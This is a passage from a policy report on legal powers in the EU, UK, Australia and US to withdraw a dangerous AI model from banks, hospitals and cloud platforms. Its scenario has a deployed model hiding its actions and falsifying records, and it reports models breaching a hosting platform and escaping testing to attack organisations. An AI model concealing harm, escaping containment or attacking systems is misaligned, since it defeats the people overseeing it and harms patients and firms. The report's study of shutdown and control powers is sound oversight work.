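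The regulator must also be satisfied that the ban "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". This condition is in tension with the test for designation in section 312L(2), which lets the Treasury designate a provider only if a failure in its services, or a disruption to them, "could threaten" that same stability or confidence. The regulator can therefore ban a provider only if it is satisfied that losing the provider will not pose the threat that justified its designation.

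### How tight the bind is

A regulator would find it very hard to justify an immediate, complete ban on one of the big cloud providers. It would have to be satisfied that losing the provider abruptly was safe, when the Treasury had designated the provider on the basis that it was not. A regulator might be able to meet that test years later, if customers had moved elsewhere, but by then the Treasury would have reason to take the provider off the list.

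"Could threaten" covers anything that might happen in a bad scenario, while "will not threaten" is a prediction about one particular ban, so narrower bans are easier to justify. An official can believe that an unplanned outage on a busy day could cause a crisis and still be satisfied that a planned withdrawal will not. But the official does have to be satisfied, so if nobody knows how many banks rely on the model for payment screening, that counts against acting.

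The scope of a ban matters even more. The Treasury can designate a provider based on all its services taken together, so designation does not imply that each one is essential. Section 312R(3) lets a regulator treat different services and kinds of firm differently. It could ban one AI model in a cloud provider's catalogue, or ban it for trading firms before banning it for clearing houses. The Bank's enforcement policy gives a similar example, in which a regulator restricts one service until the provider has resolved certain issues.

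Regulators can also phase a ban. Under the same policy, they will consider whether other providers are available and whether firms need a transitional period to leave in an orderly way. A phased ban is easier to reconcile with financial stability, but it is slower than an emergency withdrawal needs to be. The policy goes further than the Act in that regulators will also consider the resilience of any single firm that uses the provider. One badly prepared bank could therefore be an obstacle to a ban that was safe for the system as a whole.

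The stability condition also does not clearly allow the regulator to choose the less harmful option. Suppose banning a model would threaten confidence in several banks, but leaving it in place would threaten that confidence more. Read literally, the condition concerns only the effect of the ban, so the regulator could not act. A court might accept that a ban that reduces the overall danger does not "threaten" stability, but this is not explicit in the Act.

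Designating an AI developer would give regulators power over it, but could also make that power hard to use. At present, a British ban on one model would be a small restriction on a large cloud provider. To designate the developer itself, the Treasury would have to find that losing the developer's services could threaten the financial system. If the developer had one dominant model, a ban on that model would be hard to justify because it would remove the service that led to the designation.

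A ban would be slow in any case. The regulator must send a warning notice to the provider and the firms concerned, let them respond, and then send a decision notice, which any of them can challenge before the Upper Tribunal. If the two sides try to settle, the Bank ordinarily gives 28 days' notice of the talks and generally allows another 28 days for them. The Bank sends contested cases to a committee with external members. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) assigns the decision to the FCA's "executive procedures", which may be quicker. However, the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), a policy statement, describes the two approaches to enforcement as "substantively identical".

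### Directions, the faster British power

Section 312N of the Act, by contrast, sets few conditions. A regulator can direct a CTP to do or refrain from doing anything if this appears "necessary or expedient" to advance one of the regulator's objectives. The provider need not have broken a rule, and the regulator need not be satisfied that financial stability is safe. Under section 312O, the direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. The provider can object and go to the Tribunal, but in that case the direction is already in force when the provider receives it and the regulator's reasons.

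| | DORA Article 42 order | Section 312R ban | Section 312N direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Financial firms | The provider, financial firms or both | The provider |
| Fault required | The firm has not dealt with risks in a recommendation | The provider has broken a requirement | None |
| Risk of disruption | One factor to weigh | Rules out a ban that would threaten stability | No express condition |
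| Earliest effect | About a month | After warning and decision notices | At once |

The power to give directions has no stability condition, but the Bank's discretion is still limited. Its own objective is financial stability, and it could hardly call a direction expedient for that objective if the direction would cause a crisis. When considering a direction, however, the regulator can compare the dangers of acting and of not acting, which the wording on bans seems to prevent.

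Parliament also gave providers and their staff immunity from damages for following a regulator's direction, if the regulator gives it to resolve or reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system. The direction must state that purpose and tell the provider about the immunity. The immunity does not cover bad faith or certain breaches of human rights law. Without it, a cloud provider might hesitate to remove a model overnight, because it could face claims from every bank whose payments had stalled. The immunity is a rule of British law, though, so customers elsewhere might try to sue in another country's courts.

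The three regulators must consult one another before using any of these powers. The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets up a joint forum for this, whose members have authority to decide for their organisations. The Act sets no minimum length for the consultation, so a conference call might be enough. Each regulator can act alone, though they expect this to be exceptional.

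The regulators seem willing to use directions before a situation becomes desperate. The Bank of England and FCA's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) states that they may use formal powers early and "not merely as a last resort". Its example of a direction is an order to fix a risk that could cause harm. The same wording would cover an order to stop a service, but that would be a much bigger step for officials whose stated aim is to prevent disruption.

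Enforcement is the weak point. The Act lets regulators censure a provider that ignores a direction, or ban it under section 312R, but this part of the Act contains no power to fine. A ban requires a breach, and ignoring the direction counts as one. The stability condition still applies, so if a large cloud provider refused to remove a model, the regulators could not credibly threaten to cut off the whole company. They could threaten to ban only the model, but that would achieve the direction's original aim more slowly. A big provider would, however, have strong commercial reasons not to defy its regulators in public.

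### Whether anyone has used these powers

Nobody could have used the British powers before 13 July 2026, when the FCA and the other regulators began overseeing the first four CTPs. The EU has had longer, because it published its first designations in November 2025 and oversight had to begin within a month. If a Lead Overseer had opened a case in mid-December, even the slow timetable would have allowed an order by about the end of May 2026.

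UK regulators must publicise a ban, so the lack of an announcement is good evidence that none exists. It is weak evidence about directions, because the Act requires written notice to the provider but no public announcement. It is also weak evidence about Article 42 orders, which supervisors report to the Oversight Forum but are not required by the article to make public. The enforcement policies offer no precedents, because the regulators wrote them in 2024, before any provider had been designated.

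### The 48-hour case under both regimes

If the evaluators reported the dangerous model to European authorities on a Friday morning, the Lead Overseer could, by Sunday morning, have consulted the Oversight Forum, asked both clouds which financial firms use the model, and started the 30-day period for evidence. It could have issued a recommendation by then only if both clouds had sent their evidence almost immediately. An Article 42 order would still be at least a month away.

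The supervisors would have to rely on Article 50 or on informal phone calls. The European Central Bank could contact the largest banks it supervises within hours, and most would probably suspend the model voluntarily once they saw the evidence. Smaller banks, insurers and payment firms answer to dozens of other authorities, some of which would act on Friday night and others on Monday. Designation would have helped in one way, because the Lead Overseer would already know whom to call at both cloud providers.

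In the UK, the regulators could consult one another on Friday and send both cloud providers directions with immediate effect the same day. A direction can set a deadline, so the regulators could have both providers remove the model at the same minute, leaving the banks' software no second cloud to switch to. The regulators would still have to use their ordinary authority over banks to make sure the agents' passwords and access keys stopped working.

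Designation makes the withdrawal faster here because the regulators can direct only providers that the Treasury has designated. They could not direct the model's developer, which has not been designated. A cloud provider might also say that the designated company is a European subsidiary and that engineers at its American parent control the catalogue. The regulators can demand information from the parent but cannot direct it. The parent would probably comply anyway, because the subsidiary's British business depends on it.

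Regulators would need to choose the grounds for the direction carefully, because the cloud providers' immunity depends on them. If the model screens payments at several large banks, the Bank of England could reasonably describe it as a threat to financial stability, and the providers would have immunity. That description is harder to defend if banks use the model mainly to write code and draft letters. The FCA could still act to protect consumers, but a direction for that purpose alone would carry no immunity.

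Neither regime deals properly with the hospitals and ministries. In the EU, a hospital's loss of the model is a reason for the Lead Overseer to hold back, but the procedure has no equivalent provision for the harm the model might do to patients if it stays in use. The British regulators' objectives don't cover a patient hurt by a false summary of a medical record, because they concern financial stability, the soundness of financial firms, the protection of insurance policyholders and financial consumers, and integrity and competition in financial markets.

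Section 312N does not expressly confine directions to services for financial firms, so a regulator could argue in limited cases that it also covers services to other customers. If agents running in a hospital's account were attacking banks, for example, the regulator could argue that protecting the financial system required the cloud provider to remove the model for everyone. The argument would be weak without such a threat to the financial system, and the FCA describes CTP oversight as limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms.

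The most likely result is a direction that covers only banks and insurers. The cloud provider could also remove the model for its other customers, but the immunity covers only what the direction requires, so a hospital that lost the model could sue for breach of contract when a bank could not. The provider's lawyers would have a reason to advise leaving hospitals connected until somebody with authority over hospitals ordered the removal.

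## Powers that act on the provider or the AI model directly

The European Commission could disconnect the hospitals as well as the banks, because the EU's AI Act gives it power over a model's developer, whatever sector the customers work in. This power doesn't require designating the developer first. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires a kind of designation, but it lets a government agency operate a company's computers itself. In the UK, a bill in its late stages would let ministers order essential services to stop using a supplier.

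### What Article 93 allows

Article 93 applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Where "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*).

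Withdrawal and recall are terms from product safety law that the Act defines for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes back or disables products that customers already have. When a model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, switching it off does both. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that others hold.

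The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under Article 101 (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu), a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €73 billion could be fined up to about €2.2 billion, roughly six times its maximum penalty payments under DORA.

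Under Article 93, the Commission could seek the recall of a model with a dozen customers, because the power does not depend on how many organisations rely on the model. Wide use matters only indirectly, through the extra duties that the Act places on models with "systemic risk". That class depends mainly on capability, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also add a model to the class by decision, and the number of business users is one of the criteria. Wide use is therefore a reason for stricter control under the AI Act, whereas it makes a ban harder to justify under the British financial regime.

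### The steps before a recall

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, would normally try milder measures before a recall. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough. The mildest formal power is to request documents and information. The Commission's *Article 91* summary says officials may hold a structured dialogue before sending such a request.

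According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can then evaluate the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may obtain the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and any access the provider's employees have. If a model conceals its actions, evaluators could therefore examine it far more closely than a bank could.

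Most of these steps are optional in an emergency. The AI Office can choose whether to hold the dialogue, and Article 93 mentions an evaluation only in connection with risk reduction. On that wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal immediately, using evidence from outside evaluators. The provider might object that a recall is not "necessary" until milder measures have failed, but that objection would be weak if the model was hiding continuing harm.

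Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may also order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings for a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation sets no minimum notice for such an order, although it gives providers at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings in a fine case. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

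An interim order requires a prima facie finding that someone has infringed the Act, so danger alone is not enough. In the 48-hour case, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, since outsiders found the concealment. The developer could reply that it had tested the model properly and still missed the concealment.

The validity of the interim power is also in some doubt. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that a power to remove products from the market needed the approval of Parliament and the member states. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already contains the power and the regulation only provides for its urgent use. This answer seems fair, but Article 101 punishes failure to comply with a measure "requested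 under Article 93", and a provider might claim that an interim order is not such a measure. Officials could avoid the dispute by issuing an Article 93 request and an interim order together.

### What the Commission has done so far

Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the Act to simplify it. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) records that Parliament voted on 16 June on the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Article 93.

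Enforcement has been cautious. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By then it had two serious incidents to consider. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

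*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to follow up with every available measure, up to removal from the market.

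As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has therefore not used Article 93 against OpenAI or Anthropic, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Formal investigations may open in December or January.

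Those months are a poor guide to how fast it could act in an emergency. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The exemption would not cover the model in the 48-hour case, because banks and hospitals already use it.

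More worrying, the Commission may learn of danger late. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", yet a spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. But an authority that waits for a developer's report could lose much of its 48 hours before it starts. Its staff is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people when the powers took effect.

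### Australia's step-in powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. Parliament added that sector and a set of emergency powers in 2021, and extended some of the powers in 2024. The Act designates most assets by category, so officials do not have to name each cloud provider. A commercial data service counts as critical if its operator knows that it serves government bodies or handles business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. The minister can also declare individual assets critical.

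All three emergency powers need the minister's authorisation. The minister must be satisfied that an incident affecting the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical asset has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it creates a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing federal or state regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

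| Power | What the government can do | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Require a company to hand over information about the incident | The information may help officials decide whether to use other powers |
| Action direction | Order a company to do something or refrain from it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
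| Intervention | Have the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, act on the computers itself | It is a cyber security incident, a direction would not work, and the prime minister and defence minister agree |

The minister can authorise a measure orally if putting it in writing would take too long, and can skip consulting the company if the delay would defeat the measure's purpose. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. Ignoring an action direction is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages.

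These powers clearly cover stopping a service. An action direction can require a company not to do something, and an intervention can include changing how a computer works or disconnecting it from a network. The same powers could also be used to keep a service running, for example by ordering a company to restore a system.

The government can direct a company only if the company is unwilling or unable to act, so a cloud provider that is willing and able to remove a model gets no direction and therefore no immunity. A provider that feared lawsuits from customers might have to tell the government that it was unwilling to act without a direction. Officials would probably accept that, but both sides would need to agree on it quickly.

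The conditions for intervention may also not cover everything a misaligned model could do. The Act defines a cyber security incident in terms of unauthorised access to computers, or unauthorised changes or interference. This clearly covers an agent that breaks into a hospital's database, but less clearly one that falsifies records using a password the hospital gave it. Since the 2024 amendments, an action direction no longer requires a cyber security incident, so the hospital could at least receive an order.

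Large cloud companies opposed the intervention power during the debate over the law, arguing that outsiders who did not know a complex system could make an incident worse. The October 2025 AWS outage partly supports this argument, since Amazon's own engineers had no established procedure for part of the recovery. But restoring a cloud is much harder than switching off one model. Agency staff could probably disconnect a known group of machines without understanding everything on them, though they would need the company's help to find the right machines.

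### The British bill

In September 2024 the UK government named data centres as critical national infrastructure. This was a policy decision, not a legal designation. The government promised operators closer support during incidents, including from the security agencies, but ministers gained no new power to order a data centre to shut down or stay open.

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would require larger data centres, and companies that manage other organisations' IT, to secure their systems and report incidents. Ministers introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if an incident there could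 disrupt essential services and significantly affect the economy or daily life. A supplier to hospitals could qualify, which is impossible under the financial regime. Designation would impose security duties but would not itself order the supplier to stop anything.

The bill's powers to stop a service come from its national security provisions. As introduced, it would let ministers direct regulated organisations to act when national security requires it. In August 2026 the government proposed a more specific power, which Martin (2026) describes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. A senior minister could order companies to stop buying from a vendor, restrict their use of its products, or disable or remove any they had already installed. The order could apply to companies in energy, water, transport and health, and to data centres, managed service providers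 and other digital infrastructure.

The government adapted this power from the law it used to restrict equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei in Britain's 5G networks. Under that law, ministers first had to publicly designate the vendor as a security risk. The new power drops this step, which makes it faster to use. Ministers would not have to send the vendor a copy of the order either, so a model developer might learn of the order from its customers, if they were allowed to disclose it.

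Two later proposals concern AI specifically. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspections might reveal a dangerous model sooner, but as described, neither measure would let the government switch one off.

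Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment that would give the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres too if they threatened national security, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. Kelly's article includes the criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Closing a data centre in Britain would not stop a model that answers British users from abroad.

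The bill was still not law in late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament. According to the compliance website compliancehub.wiki, the bill will probably receive royal assent in late 2026 but have little practical effect before about 2028, because much of the detail depends on secondary legislation. Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee found the bill falls short of the security standards the country needs.

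Until then, ministers can use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including illness and injury. The regulations can prohibit activities, and no provider has to be designated beforehand. But ministers must consider the regulations urgently necessary and existing laws inadequate, and the regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Using an act meant for national emergencies against one AI model would also be a big political step.

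### How the powers compare

| | EU: Article 93 | Australia: action direction | Australia: intervention | UK: vendor order (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior designation | None | The affected asset must be critical | The affected asset must be critical | None for the vendor, but the recipient must be in a covered sector |
| Trigger | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A serious incident, with the company unwilling or unable to respond | A serious cyber incident that a direction would not resolve | A national security risk |
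| Who is bound | The model's provider | The company that receives the direction | The agency acts itself | The vendor's customers |
| Speed | No minimum period | Hours, if authorised orally | Hours, if three ministers agree | Depends on the final law |
| Appeal | EU courts, with no automatic suspension | Limited judicial review | Limited judicial review | Judicial review, though the vendor may not know of the order |
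| Stop or keep going | Stop | Both | Both | Stop |

Only the Australian powers can force a service to continue, and only they require that the affected asset already be critical. Legislators wrote them to protect infrastructure from incidents, so an official must weigh the damage from intervening against the damage from not intervening. Article 93 and the British vendor order address dangerous products. The Commission must consider disruption when deciding whether a recall is appropriate, but a threat to financial stability does not automatically rule out a recall, although it can rule out a British ban on a critical third party.

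### The 48-hour case again

If the evaluators reported the model to the AI Office on Friday morning, the Commission could lawfully request its withdrawal by Saturday. The request would have to name the previous version too, in case that has the same fault. It would bind the developer rather than the two cloud providers, but the developer could have both remove the model at once. Banks, hospitals and ministries across the EU would then lose access together. Customers would still have to cancel their agents' passwords and access keys.

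It is much less certain that the Commission would take that step over a weekend. It has never done so, and it would not know which hospitals use the model or for what. Designation could help indirectly. If confidentiality rules allowed the European Supervisory Authorities to share their contract registers and their contacts at the two clouds, the Commission could estimate the effect on finance within hours. It has no similar register for hospitals or ministries, so it would have to ask the developer and the cloud providers about those.

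A developer that refused the Commission's request would face a large fine, but the fine would not come by Sunday. A developer might also withdraw the model only in the EU and keep serving it elsewhere, which is all the request would require.

In Australia, the minister could authorise directions to both cloud providers on Friday night if the incident was serious enough for the country as a whole. A few false patient summaries might not qualify, but hidden changes to records at several major hospitals probably would. Because the providers' clouds are critical infrastructure, the government can reach the model through them even if its developer is abroad and uncooperative. This power is much weaker if the model runs on machines abroad, because the Act does not treat assets outside Australia as critical infrastructure.

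In the UK, the financial regulators could direct the two designated clouds to remove the model for banks, but ministers do not yet have a matching power for hospitals. If the bill passes with the August amendments, a minister could order hospitals and digital infrastructure companies to disable the model without designating its developer. But the order to hospitals would need national security grounds, which might be hard to show if the model had harmed patients without threatening anything else. Health service managers could still switch the model off in each hospital once they had found where it was being used. The government could simply tell its own ministries to stop using it.

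## The United States critical infrastructure framework and the place of cloud and AI

The model in the 48-hour case probably comes from an American developer and runs on American clouds, so the people best placed to switch it off would be in the United States. The country has had a critical infrastructure policy since 1998, but it designates whole sectors of the economy rather than companies. Sector status gives no official the power to order a service stopped, so any order to withdraw a model would need authority from some other law.

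### The definition and the 16 sectors

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that this definition is still law and that later statutes often borrow its wording. Like the EU's criteria, it concerns the harm caused by losing a system, so it gives officials a reason to protect the data centre running a misbehaving model but no reason to switch the model off.

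Presidents name critical infrastructure sectors by directive. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013 listed 16, including energy, financial services, healthcare, water and information technology. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, replaced that directive and kept all 16. Each sector has one or two lead agencies. The Department of Homeland Security leads eight sectors alone and co-leads two more, while the Treasury leads on finance and the Department of Health and Human Services on healthcare. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates the national effort.

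Lead agencies mostly work by persuasion. They keep in touch with companies, assess risks, pass on warnings and offer technical help, while the owners remain primarily responsible for their own systems. Unlike a cloud provider on the EU's list, a company in one of the sectors has no duties from that status alone. Some sectors have strong regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactors closely. But the commission's power comes from its own statutes and would remain if a president ended the nuclear sector's designation as critical infrastructure.

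The government has also struggled to decide what is critical within each sector. The Congressional Research Service reports that Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos. A more selective list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and companies told government auditors that it was of little use. The EU's registers of contracts are much better suited to an emergency because they show which suppliers serve which banks.

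### What governs in late 2026

Obama's directive relied on voluntary partnerships. Biden's memorandum said that these had reduced risk "but more must be done", and told agencies to set minimum security requirements under their existing powers. *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, called this a significant shift towards regulation. But the memorandum also gave agencies 270 days to report the worst gaps in the government's ability to enforce such requirements, and to propose legislation to fill them. Sector status therefore does not itself give agencies the powers they need to enforce these requirements.

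The Trump administration has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the system of councils in which companies and officials had met confidentially since 2006. The same month, the White House issued Executive Order 14239, which called for a review of critical infrastructure policy within 180 days. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents due under the order were still not available. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, shifts responsibility towards states and industry and promises simpler governance of the sectors, but it does not mention NSM-22 or name a replacement.

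NSM-22 and its 16 sectors therefore probably still apply, but they may not for much longer. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published by the White House on 26 November, announced a coordinated federal effort to protect critical infrastructure.

In July 2026 Homeland Security replaced the old councils with ANCHOR-CI. CISA runs it and appoints the members, and some of its councils deal with emerging threats across several sectors, CyberScoop reported. ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, according to Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. This is the closest the framework comes to the European and British practice of naming a provider, and it could be much faster. But it would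 only give the company a seat at meetings, without giving CISA any power over it.

ANCHOR-CI's charter also omits a protection that companies valued under the old system. Executives could discuss incidents together without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In the 48-hour case, two competing cloud providers have to remove a third company's product at the same time. Their lawyers might well hesitate to let them agree on this in a meeting, especially if both providers sell their own models. A British provider acting on a regulator's direction can have immunity from damages, but an American provider acting on a request from CISA would have to find protection elsewhere.

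### Where cloud and AI fit

Cloud computing is part of the information technology sector rather than a sector of its own, and the Department of Homeland Security leads that sector. Some lawmakers doubt that this is enough to protect data centers. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes Representative Andy Ogles as saying that the current framework provides no "clear, unified approach to data center security" and does not settle which agency would lead the response to an attack. The article adds that three providers hold 63% of the American market, so an attack on one of them could affect many sectors.

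AI appears in several parts of the framework. When banks use it to detect fraud or utilities use it to predict equipment failures, the user's sector determines the lead agency. Data centres fall under information technology, to the extent that the framework covers them. Model developers fit there too, but they have no category of their own. The model in the 48-hour case would therefore concern the Treasury because of the banks, the Department of Health and Human Services because of the hospitals, and Homeland Security because of the cloud providers, but no lead agency would be responsible for the model itself.

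CISA does not seem to be in a hurry to change this. Its strategic plan of October 2026 promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, 2026). A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June would require the agency to update its long-outdated cybersecurity plans for the sectors (Route Fifty, *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise*, 2026). The updated plans could include steps for withdrawing a model.

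### The narrower lists

Two lists identify the organisations that matter most. The older one comes from section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in 2013. The order requires the secretary of homeland security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects, and to notify the owners confidentially. But the secretary may not list "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services".

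The order defines neither phrase. A bank's cloud account is a service that a business buys, so on a strict reading it is neither a commercial product nor a consumer service, and the secretary could list the provider. But the exclusion seems intended to keep ordinary technology suppliers off the list. A developer would have a good argument against being listed, because a general-purpose AI model that any company can pay to use closely resembles an ordinary technology product.

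NSM-22 introduced a second list, of "systemically important entities", which are organisations that control infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause cascading harm across the country. The law firm Freshfields explains that this list also satisfies the requirement for the section 9 list. The memorandum does not repeat the exclusion for commercial technology, and "malfunction" could describe a model that works incorrectly while staying online. CISA therefore has more discretion to list a cloud provider or an AI developer than it would under section 9 alone.

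The list is secret, so the public does not know whether CISA has done so. Listed organisations get priority for federal help and information about risks, and regulators may take the list into account when they set requirements. The list doesn't authorise anyone to give orders. Its secrecy helps with emergency withdrawal because customers cannot mistake a secret label for an endorsement. But it also prevents a hospital from learning from the list that its supplier is a potential single point of failure and that the hospital ought to have an exit plan.

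Members of Congress have tried to attach duties to such a list. PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for “Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure”* describes one proposal as a middle way between regulation and the traditional voluntary standards. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

Congress did pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act that year. It will require larger companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, and companies must work out for themselves whether they qualify. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 it was still planning meetings to hear comments on it. The Act gives companies 72 hours to report, a day longer than the entire 48-hour case.

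### Two routes through financial law

Bank regulators have been able to oversee technology suppliers since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank pays another company to perform certain services, the bank's regulator can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. This authority follows from the contract, so no one has to designate the supplier. The bank must notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

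The Act lists the tasks of a 1960s bank, such as sorting cheques and calculating interest, and adds "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Screening payments with an AI model is plausibly a statistical function, but writing code is harder to fit into any of these categories. Regulators have evidently read the Act as covering at least some cloud services, since Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon site in Virginia in 2019.

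Regulators can examine a bank's suppliers, but the Act expressly extends their main enforcement powers to service companies that banks own. It is therefore doubtful whether they could order an independent cloud provider to remove a model from its catalogue. They have firmer powers over the banks. If an unsafe practice is likely to weaken a bank or harm its depositors before ordinary proceedings finish, the regulator can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has 10 days to challenge it in court. For a dangerous model that screens payments, such an order is far quicker than one under Article 42 of DORA, and it does not depend on designation.

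The other route, Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is closer to designation in the European sense. It lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate "financial market utilities" as systemically important. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which kept it in Amazon's cloud. Two members of the House, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, then asked the council to consider designating the leading cloud providers, but it did not designate them.

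The main obstacle is the definition of a financial market utility, which has to operate a multilateral system for transferring, clearing or settling payments or other financial transactions. Cloud providers only rent computers to the clearing houses that do this. The council could try to stretch the definition to cover them, but it would probably be sued and might lose.

Successful designation under Title VIII could complicate a withdrawal. A designated utility must give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect the risks it presents. It can skip the wait in an emergency, but only if the change is necessary for it to continue providing its services in a safe and sound manner. A cloud provider could reasonably use this exception to remove a model that tampers with payments. The exception fits less well if the model harms only hospital patients, although removing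 that model might not require notice at all. Title VIII would therefore probably not prevent a withdrawal, but the provider's lawyers would need to check its notice rules within the 48 hours.

| Status or law | How a provider comes under it | Does it reach cloud and AI? | Orders to stop a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector status | President names the sector | Cloud, yes; AI developers, unclear | None |
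| Section 9 list | Homeland security secretary | Doubtful because of the exclusion | None |
| Systemically important entities | CISA | Possibly, but the list is secret | None |
| Bank Service Company Act | By contract with a bank | Yes, for covered services | Mainly to the bank |
| Title VIII | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Probably not under the present definition | To the designated utility, much as to a bank |

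### The campaign for an AI sector

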